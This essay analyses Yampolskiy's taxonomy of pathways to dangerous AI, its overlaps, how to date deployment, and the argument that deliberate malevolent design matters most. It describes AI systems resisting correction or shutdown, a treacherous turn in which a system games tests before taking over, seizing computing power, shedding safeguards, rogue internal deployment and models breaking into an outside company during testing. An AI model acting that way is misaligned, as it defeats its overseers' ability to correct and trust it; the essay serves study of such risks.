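# Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of pathways to dangerous AI by timing and cause

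## The eight-cell grid and where it came from

Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies the ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system could become dangerous. Its eight-cell table, or grid, crosses two times (before and after people put the system into use) with four causes: a deliberate act, a mistake, something in the surroundings, and the system's changes to itself. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. A team led from MIT has since adapted the grid for the AI Risk Repository, a database that gathers risks from published classifications.

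Yampolskiy posted the paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in November 2015. He presented it on 13 February 2016 in Phoenix, Arizona, at the second International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society, part of that year's conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). His was one of seven contributed talks that morning, on subjects ranging from morality for robots to why a technological singularity may never happen (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016, *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*). The schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists him directly after Miles Brundage, who spoke on modeling progress in AI. AAAI published the six-page paper in its technical report on the workshop as Yampolskiy (2016), *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*.

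In the afternoon, researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, spoke about their projects. Elon Musk had donated the money, and Yampolskiy's paper acknowledges a grant from Musk and the institute. According to Conn (2016), in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, Yampolskiy also sat on the closing panel. The grid has cells for two of the worries that Conn says recurred there: that designers might use AI unethically, and that someone might hack a good system into doing something bad.

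### What counts as a dangerous system

Yampolskiy asks how an AI system became hazardous, and he takes the idea of an AI hazard from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a typology of the harms that knowledge can do, defines an artificial intelligence hazard as a computer-related risk whose threat comes mainly from the "cognitive sophistication of the program" rather than from the actuators the system has at the start, meaning the motors, weapons or other devices through which it can act. Bostrom contrasts this with a robot hazard, which comes largely from a machine's physical capabilities. His example of a robot hazard is an autonomous vehicle loaded with missiles, while his example of an AI hazard is a superintelligence that can only exchange text with its human gatekeepers and persuades them to release it.

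The grid includes cases that fall outside a strict reading of Bostrom's definition of an AI hazard. Yampolskiy's leading examples of purposeful danger are robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons, and the soldiers and drones look like what Bostrom calls robot hazards. Yampolskiy also lists an AI system infected by a computer virus, which Bostrom would classify as an information system hazard. The definition therefore explains what worried Yampolskiy, but it is a poor test of what belongs in the grid.

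The paper also sets no threshold for calling an AI dangerous. It describes a spectrum from completely benign to completely evil and counts technological unemployment as a mild danger. It adds that one community may regard a system as dangerous or illegal while another regards it as safe.

### The table

The grid classifies systems by when they acquired their undesirable properties and where those properties came from. The rows give the timing, either pre-deployment or post-deployment. On the paper's wording, this is when the system acquires the properties, not when the harm follows. The paper never defines deployment.

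Yampolskiy first divides the columns into internal and external causes. Internal causes are self-modifications that originate in the system (Independently). He then divides external causes into deliberate actions (On Purpose), side effects of poor design (By Mistake) and miscellaneous cases related to the system's surroundings (Environment). The cells of the original table contain only the letters a to h. The examples below come from the discussion that follows the table.

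| Timing | On Purpose (external) | By Mistake (external) | Environment (external) | Independently (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | a. An insider, perhaps a tester or a janitor, sabotages the software during development | c. Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | e. Researchers extract a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | g. A "seed" AI improves itself repeatedly and comes to pursue its own goals |
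| Post-deployment | b. A hacker reverses the goal of a system built to cure cancer | d. The system misinterprets an ambiguous spoken command | f. A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly | h. A superhuman system passes every test for years, then takes over |

The hacker in cell b changes a single sign in the fitness function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. If the score used to rise as cancer cases fell, it now rises as they increase, so the otherwise unchanged system works to produce more of them. Cell g depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses the gain to improve itself further. Cell h borrows the "treacherous turn" from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it no longer has to. The usual meaning of the rows applies less clearly in this last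 column. Yampolskiy writes that for self-improving systems the line between before and after deployment is very blurry, and he discusses cell h as the danger from a system that has already passed human ability.

Most of the grid's examples, such as the extraterrestrial signal, are conjecture. A few had happened by the time of the workshop, but the grid does not mark which ones. Software had bought illegal goods on hidden internet sites (cell a), stray bits had flipped in hardware (cell f), and IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, had picked up swearing from bad data (cell h).

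The one-line definitions are also a little narrower than the cells. By Mistake is defined as poor design, but cell d includes a user who gives a badly thought-out command to a system that may be working exactly as its designers intended, so in practice the column covers poor design or poor use. In *人工智能领域的安全、防御与未来*, the slides for a 2023 webinar, Yampolskiy (2023) kept the letters a to h but described By Mistake as "engineering mistakes", which does not clearly cover the careless user. He described On Purpose as the work of "not-so-ethical people", including hackers, the military, corporations, governments and cults, and reduced Independently to a runaway process of self-improvement.

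### What the paper claims

Yampolskiy writes that, to the best of his knowledge, the grid is the first systematic attempt to classify the pathways to malevolent AI. His claim applies only to pathways. He credits earlier authors with surveys of the goals that might make an AI malevolent and of the undesirable behaviours that AI systems might show at successive stages of development. His grid adds a classification of how AI becomes dangerous, by both cause and timing.

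He also makes a claim about likelihood. In films and novels, machines become self-aware, rebel and decide to destroy humanity, and the abstract calls this probably the least likely path to dangerous AI. The paper does not argue for that ranking, and cell g complicates it. There Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement one of the most likely routes to superintelligent AI, and he warns that a system on that route could become self-aware and free-willed and pursue its own goals to humanity's detriment. The two statements can both be true, since a common way of building a system may only rarely end in revolt. But a reader who wants to know how rarely will find no estimate. (The paper's main argument, that deliberately malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, is a separate matter from the layout of the table.)

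Yampolskiy does not assign probabilities to the cells or rate their severity. He does say it is highly unlikely that a bit flip would turn a friendly system unfriendly, but such loose wording cannot rank the eight cells. More important for anyone who wants to use the grid, he gives no written rules for assigning an event to a lettered cell, and he reports no trial in which several people classified the same cases. He calls the paper "essentially a classified list" and refers readers who want remedies to an earlier survey he wrote with Kaj Sotala.

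### Where the cells overlap

Yampolskiy concedes two things about the grid that matter for every later use of it.

In the paragraph that introduces the rows, Yampolskiy concedes that problematic properties may enter both before and after deployment. For example, a developer might train a system on unsafe data, and an attacker might later feed it more. The system would become dangerous before deployment and more dangerous afterwards, but the table has no cell for "both". Anyone classifying the case must either pick one row or enter it twice.

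In the conclusions, Yampolskiy makes a broader concession that most types of problem could appear in several categories, and says he listed each where it was most likely to occur. Bad data, for example, can lead to at least four of the eight cells, depending on who supplied it, when, and which document the coder uses. The paper puts Watson's swearing in cell h, among the dangers of superhuman self-improving systems, although it gives the cause as learning from bad data. Deliberately supplying unsafe data belongs in cell a. In his 2023 slides, Yampolskiy lists bad data among the engineering mistakes of cells c and d.

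When a problem could fit several cells, Yampolskiy lists it where it is most likely to occur. Applying this rule requires knowing how likely the problem is in each cell, but the paper gives no such figures, so the placement in effect reflects his judgement. This is harmless in a survey meant to show the range of possible dangers, but it matters to anyone counting entries per cell, because the totals depend partly on where he placed problems that fit more than one.

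Some of the overlap probably arises because Yampolskiy does not settle on what the grid classifies. He describes the matrix as sorting AI systems, but he refers to pathways in the title and types of problem in the conclusions. These units differ because one system can have several problems, and several pathways can lead to the same problem. If the grid classifies systems, a drone with a design flaw that a hacker later exploits needs more than one letter. If it classifies the single event through which a danger entered, the flaw and the hack each get a letter, and most of the conflict goes away.

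### How to judge a classification

Computer security had faced this kind of problem before, and its standards are relevant here because Yampolskiy describes AI safety research as a sub-field of cybersecurity. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) aimed to give the field a shared vocabulary for attacks. Their report also includes an older taxonomy that sorts security flaws by genesis, or how they arose, which is close to Yampolskiy's question about AI. According to CTOvision's post about their work, which has the same title, a good taxonomy should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive and unambiguous, among other things.

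Categories are mutually exclusive if putting a case in one rules out all the others. Practitioners use this textbook standard too. Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and CSIRTs*, written for police forces and computer security incident response teams, lists mutually exclusive categories among the good practices it adopted from those teams. By Yampolskiy's own account, the grid does not meet this standard.

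The grid does better at covering every case, though partly because it has a catch-all category. Any moment falls before or after deployment, once someone has defined when deployment happened. Environment covers miscellaneous external causes, so few are left out. The grid covers internal causes less well, because it includes only self-modification. A system that nobody sabotaged and that never modifies itself could still learn something harmful from ordinary training data. It fits the grid only if the training counts as a design mistake.

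Unambiguous categories are clear enough that different people apply them alike. Good definitions help, but the way to find out is to have several coders classify the same cases separately and measure their inter-rater agreement, usually with a correction for luck. A common version is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both coders spread their answers evenly over eight cells, chance alone gives agreement on one case in eight, or 12.5%. Agreement on 60% of cases would then give a kappa of about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. Without coding rules and without a trial, the 2016 grid has no such figure.

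Yampolskiy seems to have built the grid ad hoc, as none of his paper's 46 references deals with how to construct or test a classification. It would be unfair to fault him for this, because few people were doing otherwise. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed the literature of their own field and found that authors had mostly built taxonomies ad hoc.

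### The preprint and the workshop text

The version listed as the workshop paper in the University of Louisville's repository has the same table, definitions and examples as the preprint, and it contains both concessions, so a reader can cite either for the grid. Most of the differences are small. In the workshop version, Yampolskiy thanks Tony Barrett and Alexey Turchin as well as Seth Baum for comments, and the proceedings spell out "Artificial Intelligence" in the title.

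The workshop text makes one significant addition to the preprint. Near the end, Yampolskiy writes that deciding what is a "malevolent AI" and what is merely a more effective military weapon becomes an important problem in AI safety research. He thereby concedes that the boundary of the On Purpose column, on which the paper's main argument rests, still has to be worked out.

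## Deciding when a system became dangerous

Yampolskiy describes the rows of his 2016 matrix in two ways. He introduces the matrix as sorting AI systems by the stage at which they "became dangerous", but in the next sentence he describes the stages as times when a system can "acquire its undesirable properties". A system can acquire a bad property long before it endangers anyone, so someone classifying a case could put it in different rows depending on which description they follow.

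### Entry, activation and harm

The timing row does not distinguish between three moments: entry, when the flaw or hostile intention gets into the system; activation, when it first changes what the system does; and harm, when it hurts somebody. If a user types a disastrous command, all three may occur within a minute, and the person classifying the case can ignore the difference.

They can also be months apart. In an invented example, a company is building a system that recommends drug doses for hospital patients. In March a programmer writes a routine that assumes every body weight is in kilograms, which is true of all the test data. In June a hospital starts using the system. In September the hospital connects a clinic that records weights in pounds, and the system begins to recommend about 2.2 times the correct dose for that clinic's patients. A 70 kg patient's weight is recorded as "154",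 so a drug given at 2 mg per kilogram comes out at 308 mg instead of 140 mg. Pharmacists catch the errors for several weeks, but in November they miss one, and the overdose injures a patient.

If the company had connected the clinic's data in May, a month before launch, and nobody had checked the results, one of the three answers would change, even though the code and the injury would be the same.

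| Moment the coder goes by | Clinic connected in September | Clinic connected in May |
|---|---|---|
| Entry (the programmer writes the routine) | c | c |
| Activation (the system first recommends an overdose) | d | c |
| Harm (the patient is injured) | d | d |

Coders can disagree even about when the flaw entered the system. It seems more natural to say that it was there from the start, because the routine lacked a check on units. But a second coder could reasonably say that it entered only when somebody connected the clinic, since the programmer's assumption held for every record in March. The two will discover that they disagree only if they write down their interpretations.

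### Yampolskiy's own placements

Yampolskiy uses more than one of the three moments to decide when a system became dangerous. His cell c, for mistakes before deployment, includes bugs in the source code and goals misaligned with human values. His cell d, for mistakes after deployment, includes undetected bugs, design mistakes and misaligned goals that a system "may still contain" once people are using it. The word "still" implies that these errors existed before deployment, so the dose bug could illustrate either cell.

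Cell c also includes a failure to make the system cooperate with its maintainers. The designers discover a mistake after deployment and try to fix it, but the system resists. All the trouble comes after deployment, yet Yampolskiy classifies this failure by when the flaw entered the system. If he had classified the undetected bugs in cell d the same way, they would have moved to cell c. Cell d would have kept the problems that begin in use, such as badly thought-out commands, conflicts between incompatible orders, and a system that becomes unpredictable as it evolves.

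A stranger placement is in cell b, which covers deliberate danger after deployment. Researchers are testing an unsafe system in a dedicated laboratory, and nobody ever intends to deploy it. Hackers, or activists who believe that all intelligent beings should be free, help it escape. If the rows record when a system became unsafe, this case belongs in the top row, for danger before deployment, because the system was unsafe before it escaped. Bostrom's definition of an AI hazard also supports the top row, since the activists gave the program access to the world without adding to its cognitive sophistication. Cell b works only if an escape counts as a deployment, or if the row records when the dangerous system got out.

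It is also hard to reconcile with cell a, which includes hackers who break into unfinished software projects and modify or steal the source code. Thieves who copy an unsafe system and run it at home have done much the same thing as activists who free it, yet the theft is in the top row and the escape is in the bottom one.

The treacherous turn, which Yampolskiy puts in cell h, raises the same problem. A system that pretends to be benign is already hiding its intention, so it must have acquired that intention before the first test it gamed. The pretence is itself a change in behaviour, so if the developers ran that test before release, activation also came before release, and only the takeover has to come afterwards.

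Yampolskiy tends to classify pathways by their origin in the top row and by their consequences in the bottom row. This makes sense in a survey, where a reader looks at the bottom row to see what can go wrong with a running system. But no single rule for when a system became dangerous will reproduce all his placements, so a coder who wants consistent results will have to change some of them.

### Self-improving systems

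In the Independently column, Yampolskiy finds the boundary between pre-deployment and post-deployment "very blurry", so he suggests instead separating the time before the system reaches "human+ intelligence" from the time after.

Yampolskiy gives no reason beyond the fact that these systems improve themselves, but the reason is easy to supply. With ordinary software, engineers change the program and then users run it, so the deployment date is a clue to who could have introduced a flaw. A self-improving system changes as it runs. If it rewrites its own code in the laboratory one week and on a customer's computers the next, the same process is happening in both places, and the deployment date is little help in working out where a new goal came from.

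The capability threshold does matter for safety. Yampolskiy expects an advanced self-improving system to check its internal model against the real world and remove any friendliness mechanisms its designers added, treating them as biases that reason does not require. If he is right, a safeguard that worked on a weaker system could fail on a stronger one, before or after release.

As a coding rule, though, the threshold is worse than the date. People can usually look up a release date, but the paper has no test for "human+ intelligence", and a system may beat people at some tasks and lose to them at others. The threshold and the date can also classify the same system differently. A superhuman system in a sealed laboratory belongs in cell h, labelled "post-deployment", although nobody has deployed it, while a weak self-modifying program with a million users belongs in cell g, labelled "pre-deployment".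 The total for the bottom row therefore combines three counts of what happened after deployment with one count of what happened after a system passed the intelligence threshold. Yampolskiy also expects a superhuman system to cycle through many of the dangers he describes in cell g, so the lists for the two cells would overlap even if the threshold were clear.

### What counts as deployment

In the other six cells the rows keep their ordinary names, and the coder needs a deployment date. There are at least three candidates: the day the developer releases the system to end users, the day its own staff start using it, and the day it first gets access to outside systems during training or testing. These dates can be far apart. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A flaw that entered during those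 six months would count as pre-deployment under the release date but post-deployment under the date of first internal use.

Lawmakers have had to choose among these dates because legal duties depend on them. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines two terms related to deployment, though the Act does not define deployment itself. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available on the Union market. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer who will be the first to use it or for the supplier's "own use in the Union". A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

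The phrase "own use" seems to cover a company that runs its own system on its own premises. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, argues that it can. But he calls the matter an open question, partly because the Act treats systems and models differently. For general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, the Act refers only to placing on the market. One of its introductory recitals closes most of that gap. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, a model is exempt from this rule only if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's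 rights, and the model is not one with systemic risk. That last category is for the most capable models, so the ones that worry safety researchers most would not qualify for the exemption.

American legislators mostly chose the date of external release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU rules with two state laws and a federal bill. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both cover the most advanced models, define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The federal bill similarly counts a system as deployed only after it leaves the developer's custody. The two state laws cover internal use in separate provisions. One of these requires large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively".

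The cell assigned to an event can depend on which of these definitions a coder uses. Suppose thousands of a company's engineers use a model every day, but nobody outside the company has ever used it. If an engineer deliberately gives it harmful instructions, the danger arises after deployment under Pistillo's reading of the EU Act (cell b) but before deployment under the American definitions (cell a).

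Researchers who study the problem have mostly stopped treating deployment as one thing. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". They also examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from both development and external release. They consider a system internally deployed once it is performing tasks and generating value inside the organisation, and in development while people are still building it and it is not yet operational.

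The distinction matters because a model can cause harm before its release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, describes three ways this can happen. Outsiders may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended during internal use or training. METR warns against treating undeployed systems as "completely safe", but a careless reader could interpret the grid's top row that way.

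In early 2026, METR assessed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. A deployment in this sense can happen without anyone deciding on it, and the grid does not allow for that if its rows refer to people putting a system into use.

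Access to outside systems is the hardest of the three dates to place. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as testing outside a laboratory or simulation, and such testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if it meets certain legal conditions. So a system could be dealing with real people and still be pre-deployment in law. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A coder who dates danger by when harm occurs and equates deployment with release would have to put damage to an outside company in the pre-deployment row, along with a bug in code that nobody has yet run.

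### Systems that keep changing

All these definitions depend on there being a specific day to identify, and Kwon and Casper doubt that there always is one. As a company's staff find new uses for an internal model and give it more permissions, they may go from experimenting with it to relying on it every day, with no single moment that clearly counts as deployment. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January. Throughout February, engineers fine-tune it daily (train it further on new data) and connect it to more tools. By March its capabilities may be substantially different, although each change looked minor. The company may also split one assessed system into several variants that then develop separately.

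Public products also change after release, so the timing of a flaw can depend on what counts as "the system". Suppose a company launches a chatbot in January and retrains it in October, and the retraining makes it worse at refusing dangerous requests. If the chatbot is one system launched in January, the flaw entered after deployment and belongs in cell d. If the October version is a separate system, the flaw entered before its release and belongs in cell c.

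Under EU law, whether a modified model counts as new depends partly on who modified it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, explains that further development by the original provider never creates a new model, whether it happens before or after the model is placed on the market. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. Coders should be wary of this rule because it makes sense for assigning legal duties but less sense for deciding how a danger arose, since identical retraining can count differently depending on who did it.

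The choice also affects how many flaws fall in each row. If a coder counts from the first launch, more of a product's flaws fall in the bottom row the longer it stays in use, including flaws that its own engineers introduced in training. If a coder counts by version, those flaws go in the top row, and the bottom row keeps only flaws that entered a version while it was running. The second method seems more useful because it separates problems that a developer could have caught before shipping an update from problems that arose afterward.

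### A rule for the timing row

The following rule is not in the 2016 paper, but it stays close to the paper's phrase about acquiring undesirable properties.

1. Identify the version of the system that caused the harm or could cause it. Changes that the system makes to itself while people are using it belong to the version already running. (What counts as self-modification is a question about the columns.)
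2. Count that version as deployed from the first day on which anyone relied on it for real work, including the developer's own staff. Tests do not count, but note whether the system had outside access during them.
3. Choose the row by entry. If the flaw or intention got into the system before that day, use the top row, and otherwise the bottom one.
4. Write the dates of activation and harm beside the letter.

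The main argument for dating the danger from when the flaw entered the system is that the time and the cause, which the grid's columns record, then refer to the same event. A coder who takes the cause from a programmer's error in March and the time from a patient's injury in November is using one letter for two events. Dating by entry also makes the definition of deployment matter less, because a dispute over the deployment date affects only the flaws that entered between the proposed dates. For GPT-4, those would be flaws from a single half-year.

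Under this rule, the dose bug goes in cell c no matter when the clinic joins, and the hacker who reverses the goal of a cancer-curing system stays in cell b. The unsafe laboratory system moves to the top row, in the column that matches why it was unsafe, and the escape goes in the notes.

The rule places some cases differently than Yampolskiy does, most of all in cell d, where it removes undetected bugs. Tallies made with the rule therefore can't be compared with tallies that follow his examples. The rule may also differ from the coding in the AI Risk Repository, whose coders had to decide for themselves what counted as deployment.

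"Real work" is also nearly as vague as "extensively". Pistillo's method for separating scientific research from product development in the AI Act helps a little. He borrows two tests from the EU's chemicals law: the scale of the activity and its purpose. That law treats work as scientific research only if it is done under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. A coder could ask whether a handful of researchers were running a model to learn about it, or whether whole departments were using its output. AI has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit, so borderline cases will remain.

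If the letter is chosen by when the danger entered the system, a flaw from training goes in the pre-deployment row whether it caused harm during internal use or ten years after release. A safety team needs to know which happened. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use because harm can come that early. The rule therefore also requires the other two dates. If a coder omits them, the table cannot show when people were exposed.

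The biggest problem is finding evidence of when the danger entered the system. Harm is usually the easiest moment to date, because there is a victim or a damaged system. The danger may have entered months earlier, in a training run whose records the developer has not published, and even the developer may not know which data produced a harmful tendency. A treacherous turn is harder still, because the system is hiding the intention that the coder has to date. In such cases the coder should record the row as unknown and leave the case out of any count by timing.

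## Telling deliberate danger from accident

After establishing when a danger entered a system, someone classifying it must identify the cause. Four of the grid's eight cells cover human causes. Cells a and b are labelled "On Purpose", and c and d "By Mistake". Yampolskiy's main argument rests on the distinction between these two columns, but some of his examples are not in the column his definitions imply.

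### What people do on purpose

Cell a begins with ordinary malicious software, such as viruses, spyware and worms. Yampolskiy thinks the results would be disastrous if such software ever gained real intelligence. He then discusses criminal tools that run illegal markets, trade on inside information or cheat on taxes, while shielding their makers from legal responsibility. He expects AI to automate "practically all crimes" as it improves.

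Yampolskiy also puts weapons in cell a. He considers them the main kind of purposefully dangerous machine because, he says, militaries fund most AI researchers, though he cites no source for this. When he wrote, a human still approved each decision to kill. He regards this as a logistical limitation that armies could drop at any time, since the technology does not require it.

Cell a also includes cases where the builders are innocent and somebody else, such as an insider, a hacker or a supplier of unsafe data, makes their harmless project dangerous. Yampolskiy's main argument is about builders who want a dangerous machine.

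In cell b, the system was safe when people began to use it. Someone may then lie to it or order it to do something illegal. Yampolskiy expects companies to sell general AI software that lets buyers "just add goals", which would make harmful orders very easy to give. An attacker could also hack the system, infect it with a computer virus, or expose it to what he calls a cognitive virus, an idea that takes hold of a machine the way a cult's teaching takes hold of a person. A system that cares about its own survival or somebody's safety could also be blackmailed.

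*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) borrows a distinction from Brundage and colleagues that can be used to divide this cell. Malicious use means using AI intentionally to achieve a harmful outcome, and malicious abuse means exploiting the AI system itself. Harmful orders are malicious use, while hacks and viruses are malicious abuse. The division is useful because the defences differ. A developer can train a system to refuse a harmful order, but refusal training does little against an intruder who can rewrite the system. False information falls somewhere between the two, since the liar neither breaks in nor asks for anything openly harmful.

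### What people get wrong

Yampolskiy says design mistakes are probably the most discussed source of trouble with future AI. The general worry in cell c is that designers will build the "wrong AI", one that lacks the properties they wanted or has drives they did not want, such as a drive for dominance. The cause might be a bug, misaligned goals, or a fitness function that gives one factor far too much weight.

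The cell also includes more exotic mistakes. Engineers hoping for a human-friendly machine might upload the brain of a person nobody had vetted, and end up with one that has greed and envy and much more power to act on them. Engineers might also teach a machine to react emotionally, which Yampolskiy considers dangerous because emotion interferes with rational behaviour.

The last mistake in cell c, failing to make the system cooperate with its maintainers, is worse than most because it prevents people from repairing the others. Yampolskiy expects a system to protect itself unless its designers have explicitly made it corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. If a system resists updates, a bug that an update would otherwise fix may be permanent.

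Cell d includes failures of communication. "Recognize speech" can sound like "wreck a nice beach", so a machine that follows spoken commands may act on the wrong phrase. An interface that reads the user's thoughts might carry out a subconscious wish or a nightmare. The cell also includes foolish requests that the machine understands perfectly.

Yampolskiy then adds dangers in which nobody gives a bad command. For example, a program designed only to answer questions might seize computing power to answer them better, an artificial lawyer might find a dangerous loophole, or a system charged with protecting humanity might act like an overly strict parent. If a coder dates each danger by when it entered the system, most of these belong in cell c, because the troublesome goal was there before release.

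*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes a distinction like the one between these columns, assigning accidental or unintended behaviour to safety and deliberate attacks to security. Cells c and d would then fall under safety, and cells a and b under security. Yampolskiy treats AI safety as part of cybersecurity, so he can call malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, whereas the 2025 paper would class it as a security problem. The 2025 paper also uses "misuse" in both the safety and security senses. It counts a user's reliance on a model's false medical advice as misuse in the safety sense, so coders cannot infer intent to harm from the word alone.

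### The argument for putting deliberate design first

Yampolskiy's main argument takes only a few sentences, which he spreads over the discussion of cell a and the conclusions. Written out as steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. A designer who wants a dangerous system can include every kind of unsafe component that could otherwise arise by accident.
2. A system made malevolent on purpose is therefore the most dangerous kind, and the hardest to defend against.
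3. Critics of AI safety research say that the supposed dangers are side effects of particular designs and may never appear. They cannot say this about a system that somebody built to do harm.
4. Intentional malevolent design is therefore the most important problem in AI safety.

The first step does support a conclusion about the worst case. Let $A$ be the set of dangerous systems that could arise by accident, $D$ the set that a malicious designer could build, and $h(x)$ the harm that system $x$ would do. If everything in $A$ is also in $D$, then

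$$\max_{x \in D} h(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in A} h(x).$$

The inequality means that the worst deliberate system is at least as bad as the worst accidental one. It allows a tie and has no term for how likely either system is. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and by that definition, comparing worst cases cannot show which problem matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that malicious designers have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 100,000 deaths, and that accidents have a 1 in 50 chance of causing 20,000. Malice would then cause an expected 100 deaths a year and accidents 400, even though the malicious event is five times as deadly. Yampolskiy gives no figures for either, so his fourth step does not follow from his second.

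The first step also depends on who the designer is. In *Unethical Research*, a companion paper on how someone might create a malevolent AI, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) list eleven kinds of people or organisations that might try, and acknowledge that these would have "varying degrees of competence and success". A doomsday cult cannot include a component it does not know how to build. If the large laboratories are well ahead of everyone who wants to cause harm, one of their accidents could involve a system that no malicious group could build, in which case $A$ is no longer contained in $D$.

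The most capable candidates on the list are militaries, governments and corporations. They want dominance, control or a monopoly, all of which require the world to survive. Only the doomsday cults clearly want to harm everybody, although the list also includes psychopaths who want to enter the history books by any means. Yampolskiy's worry about systems that are "maximally unfriendly by design" therefore applies to few of the candidates, and to hardly any with large budgets.

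### The best reply

The best reply to the point about capability is that a malicious designer can build on someone else's work. Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is effectively in the position of its designer, according to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). The thief can then change the model's behaviour with alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as they want. This is already a practical concern, since *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that experts believe determined states could steal the weights of the most advanced models. Pistono and Yampolskiy add that if developers release their code openly, people without much technical skill might turn a safe product into a malevolent one. They also expect, however, that with more people reading the code, more would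 fix it.

Theft and open release largely fix the problem with the first step, because they give malicious people access to whatever the laboratories have built. But a stolen system is only as capable as the laboratory's original, so how bad the deliberate case can get depends on what legitimate developers build and how well they guard it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that when many people have access to a powerful technology, one of them is enough to cause devastation. Deliberate misuse can be likely even when each person is unlikely to attempt it. If each of $n$ people independently has a small chance $p$ of misusing the technology in a given year, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 1,000 people and a chance of 0.1% each, that is about 63%.

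This calculation applies equally well to carelessness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice, and gives the example of a research team that releases a biological AI system to everyone in the hope of saving lives. Careless people surely outnumber murderous ones. The number of actors is a good reason to expect that somebody will cause deliberate harm sooner or later, but not to expect deliberate harm more than accidents.

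Yampolskiy could have made a stronger case that deliberate danger is the hardest kind to defend against by arguing that attackers adapt. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and its developers fix 99. If accidents trigger flaws at random, there will be 99% fewer accidents, but an attacker who can search for the remaining flaw is only delayed. This argument requires no assumption about which unsafe components a designer could include. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* makes a similar point about testing: to rule out misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities.

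Neglect was also a reasonable argument for studying deliberate danger. Yampolskiy says most AI safety work in 2016 dealt with poor design, and Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of hundreds of papers proposing ways to build a safe machine but none on how someone would design a malevolent one. Another researcher can be more useful on a small problem that nobody is studying than on a large one that hundreds are. But this argument weakens as more people take up the subject, and it holds only if research can achieve something. In 2016 Yampolskiy thought very little could be done until governments made creating malevolent AI a crime. He mentions the hope that an early benevolent superintelligence might stop later malevolent ones, but considers it very likely to fail. If he is right, the most useful work on deliberate danger may be legal rather than technical.

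Together, the replies justify taking deliberate danger as seriously as accidental danger, which few people did when Yampolskiy wrote, but they do not justify ranking it first.

### Whether the critics have an answer

Yampolskiy's third step is about persuasion. He returned to it in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of the reasons people give for dismissing the risks of AI. He calls malevolent AI the strongest argument against the sceptics, because somebody might show that a particular accident will not happen, but "nothing could be done" about a person who designs a dangerous system on purpose.

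Richard Loosemore was one of the critics Yampolskiy had in mind in 2016, and the point holds against him. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Loosemore attacks stories in which a machine told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing chemicals. He argues that a system intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, so it would not insist on a plan its programmers were protesting against. He blames the stories on one class of design, in which the machine reasons by rigid logic and treats its conclusions as final. He expects that even a system built that way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer.

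This argument is about systems that their makers "programmed to be friendly", and Loosemore never discusses a malicious maker. His remedy could even make a malicious maker's system more dangerous. He suggests that part of the program should compare the system's motives with what its programmers said they intended. If the programmers intended a massacre, a system with that motive would pass the check, and any tendency to hold back would be corrected.

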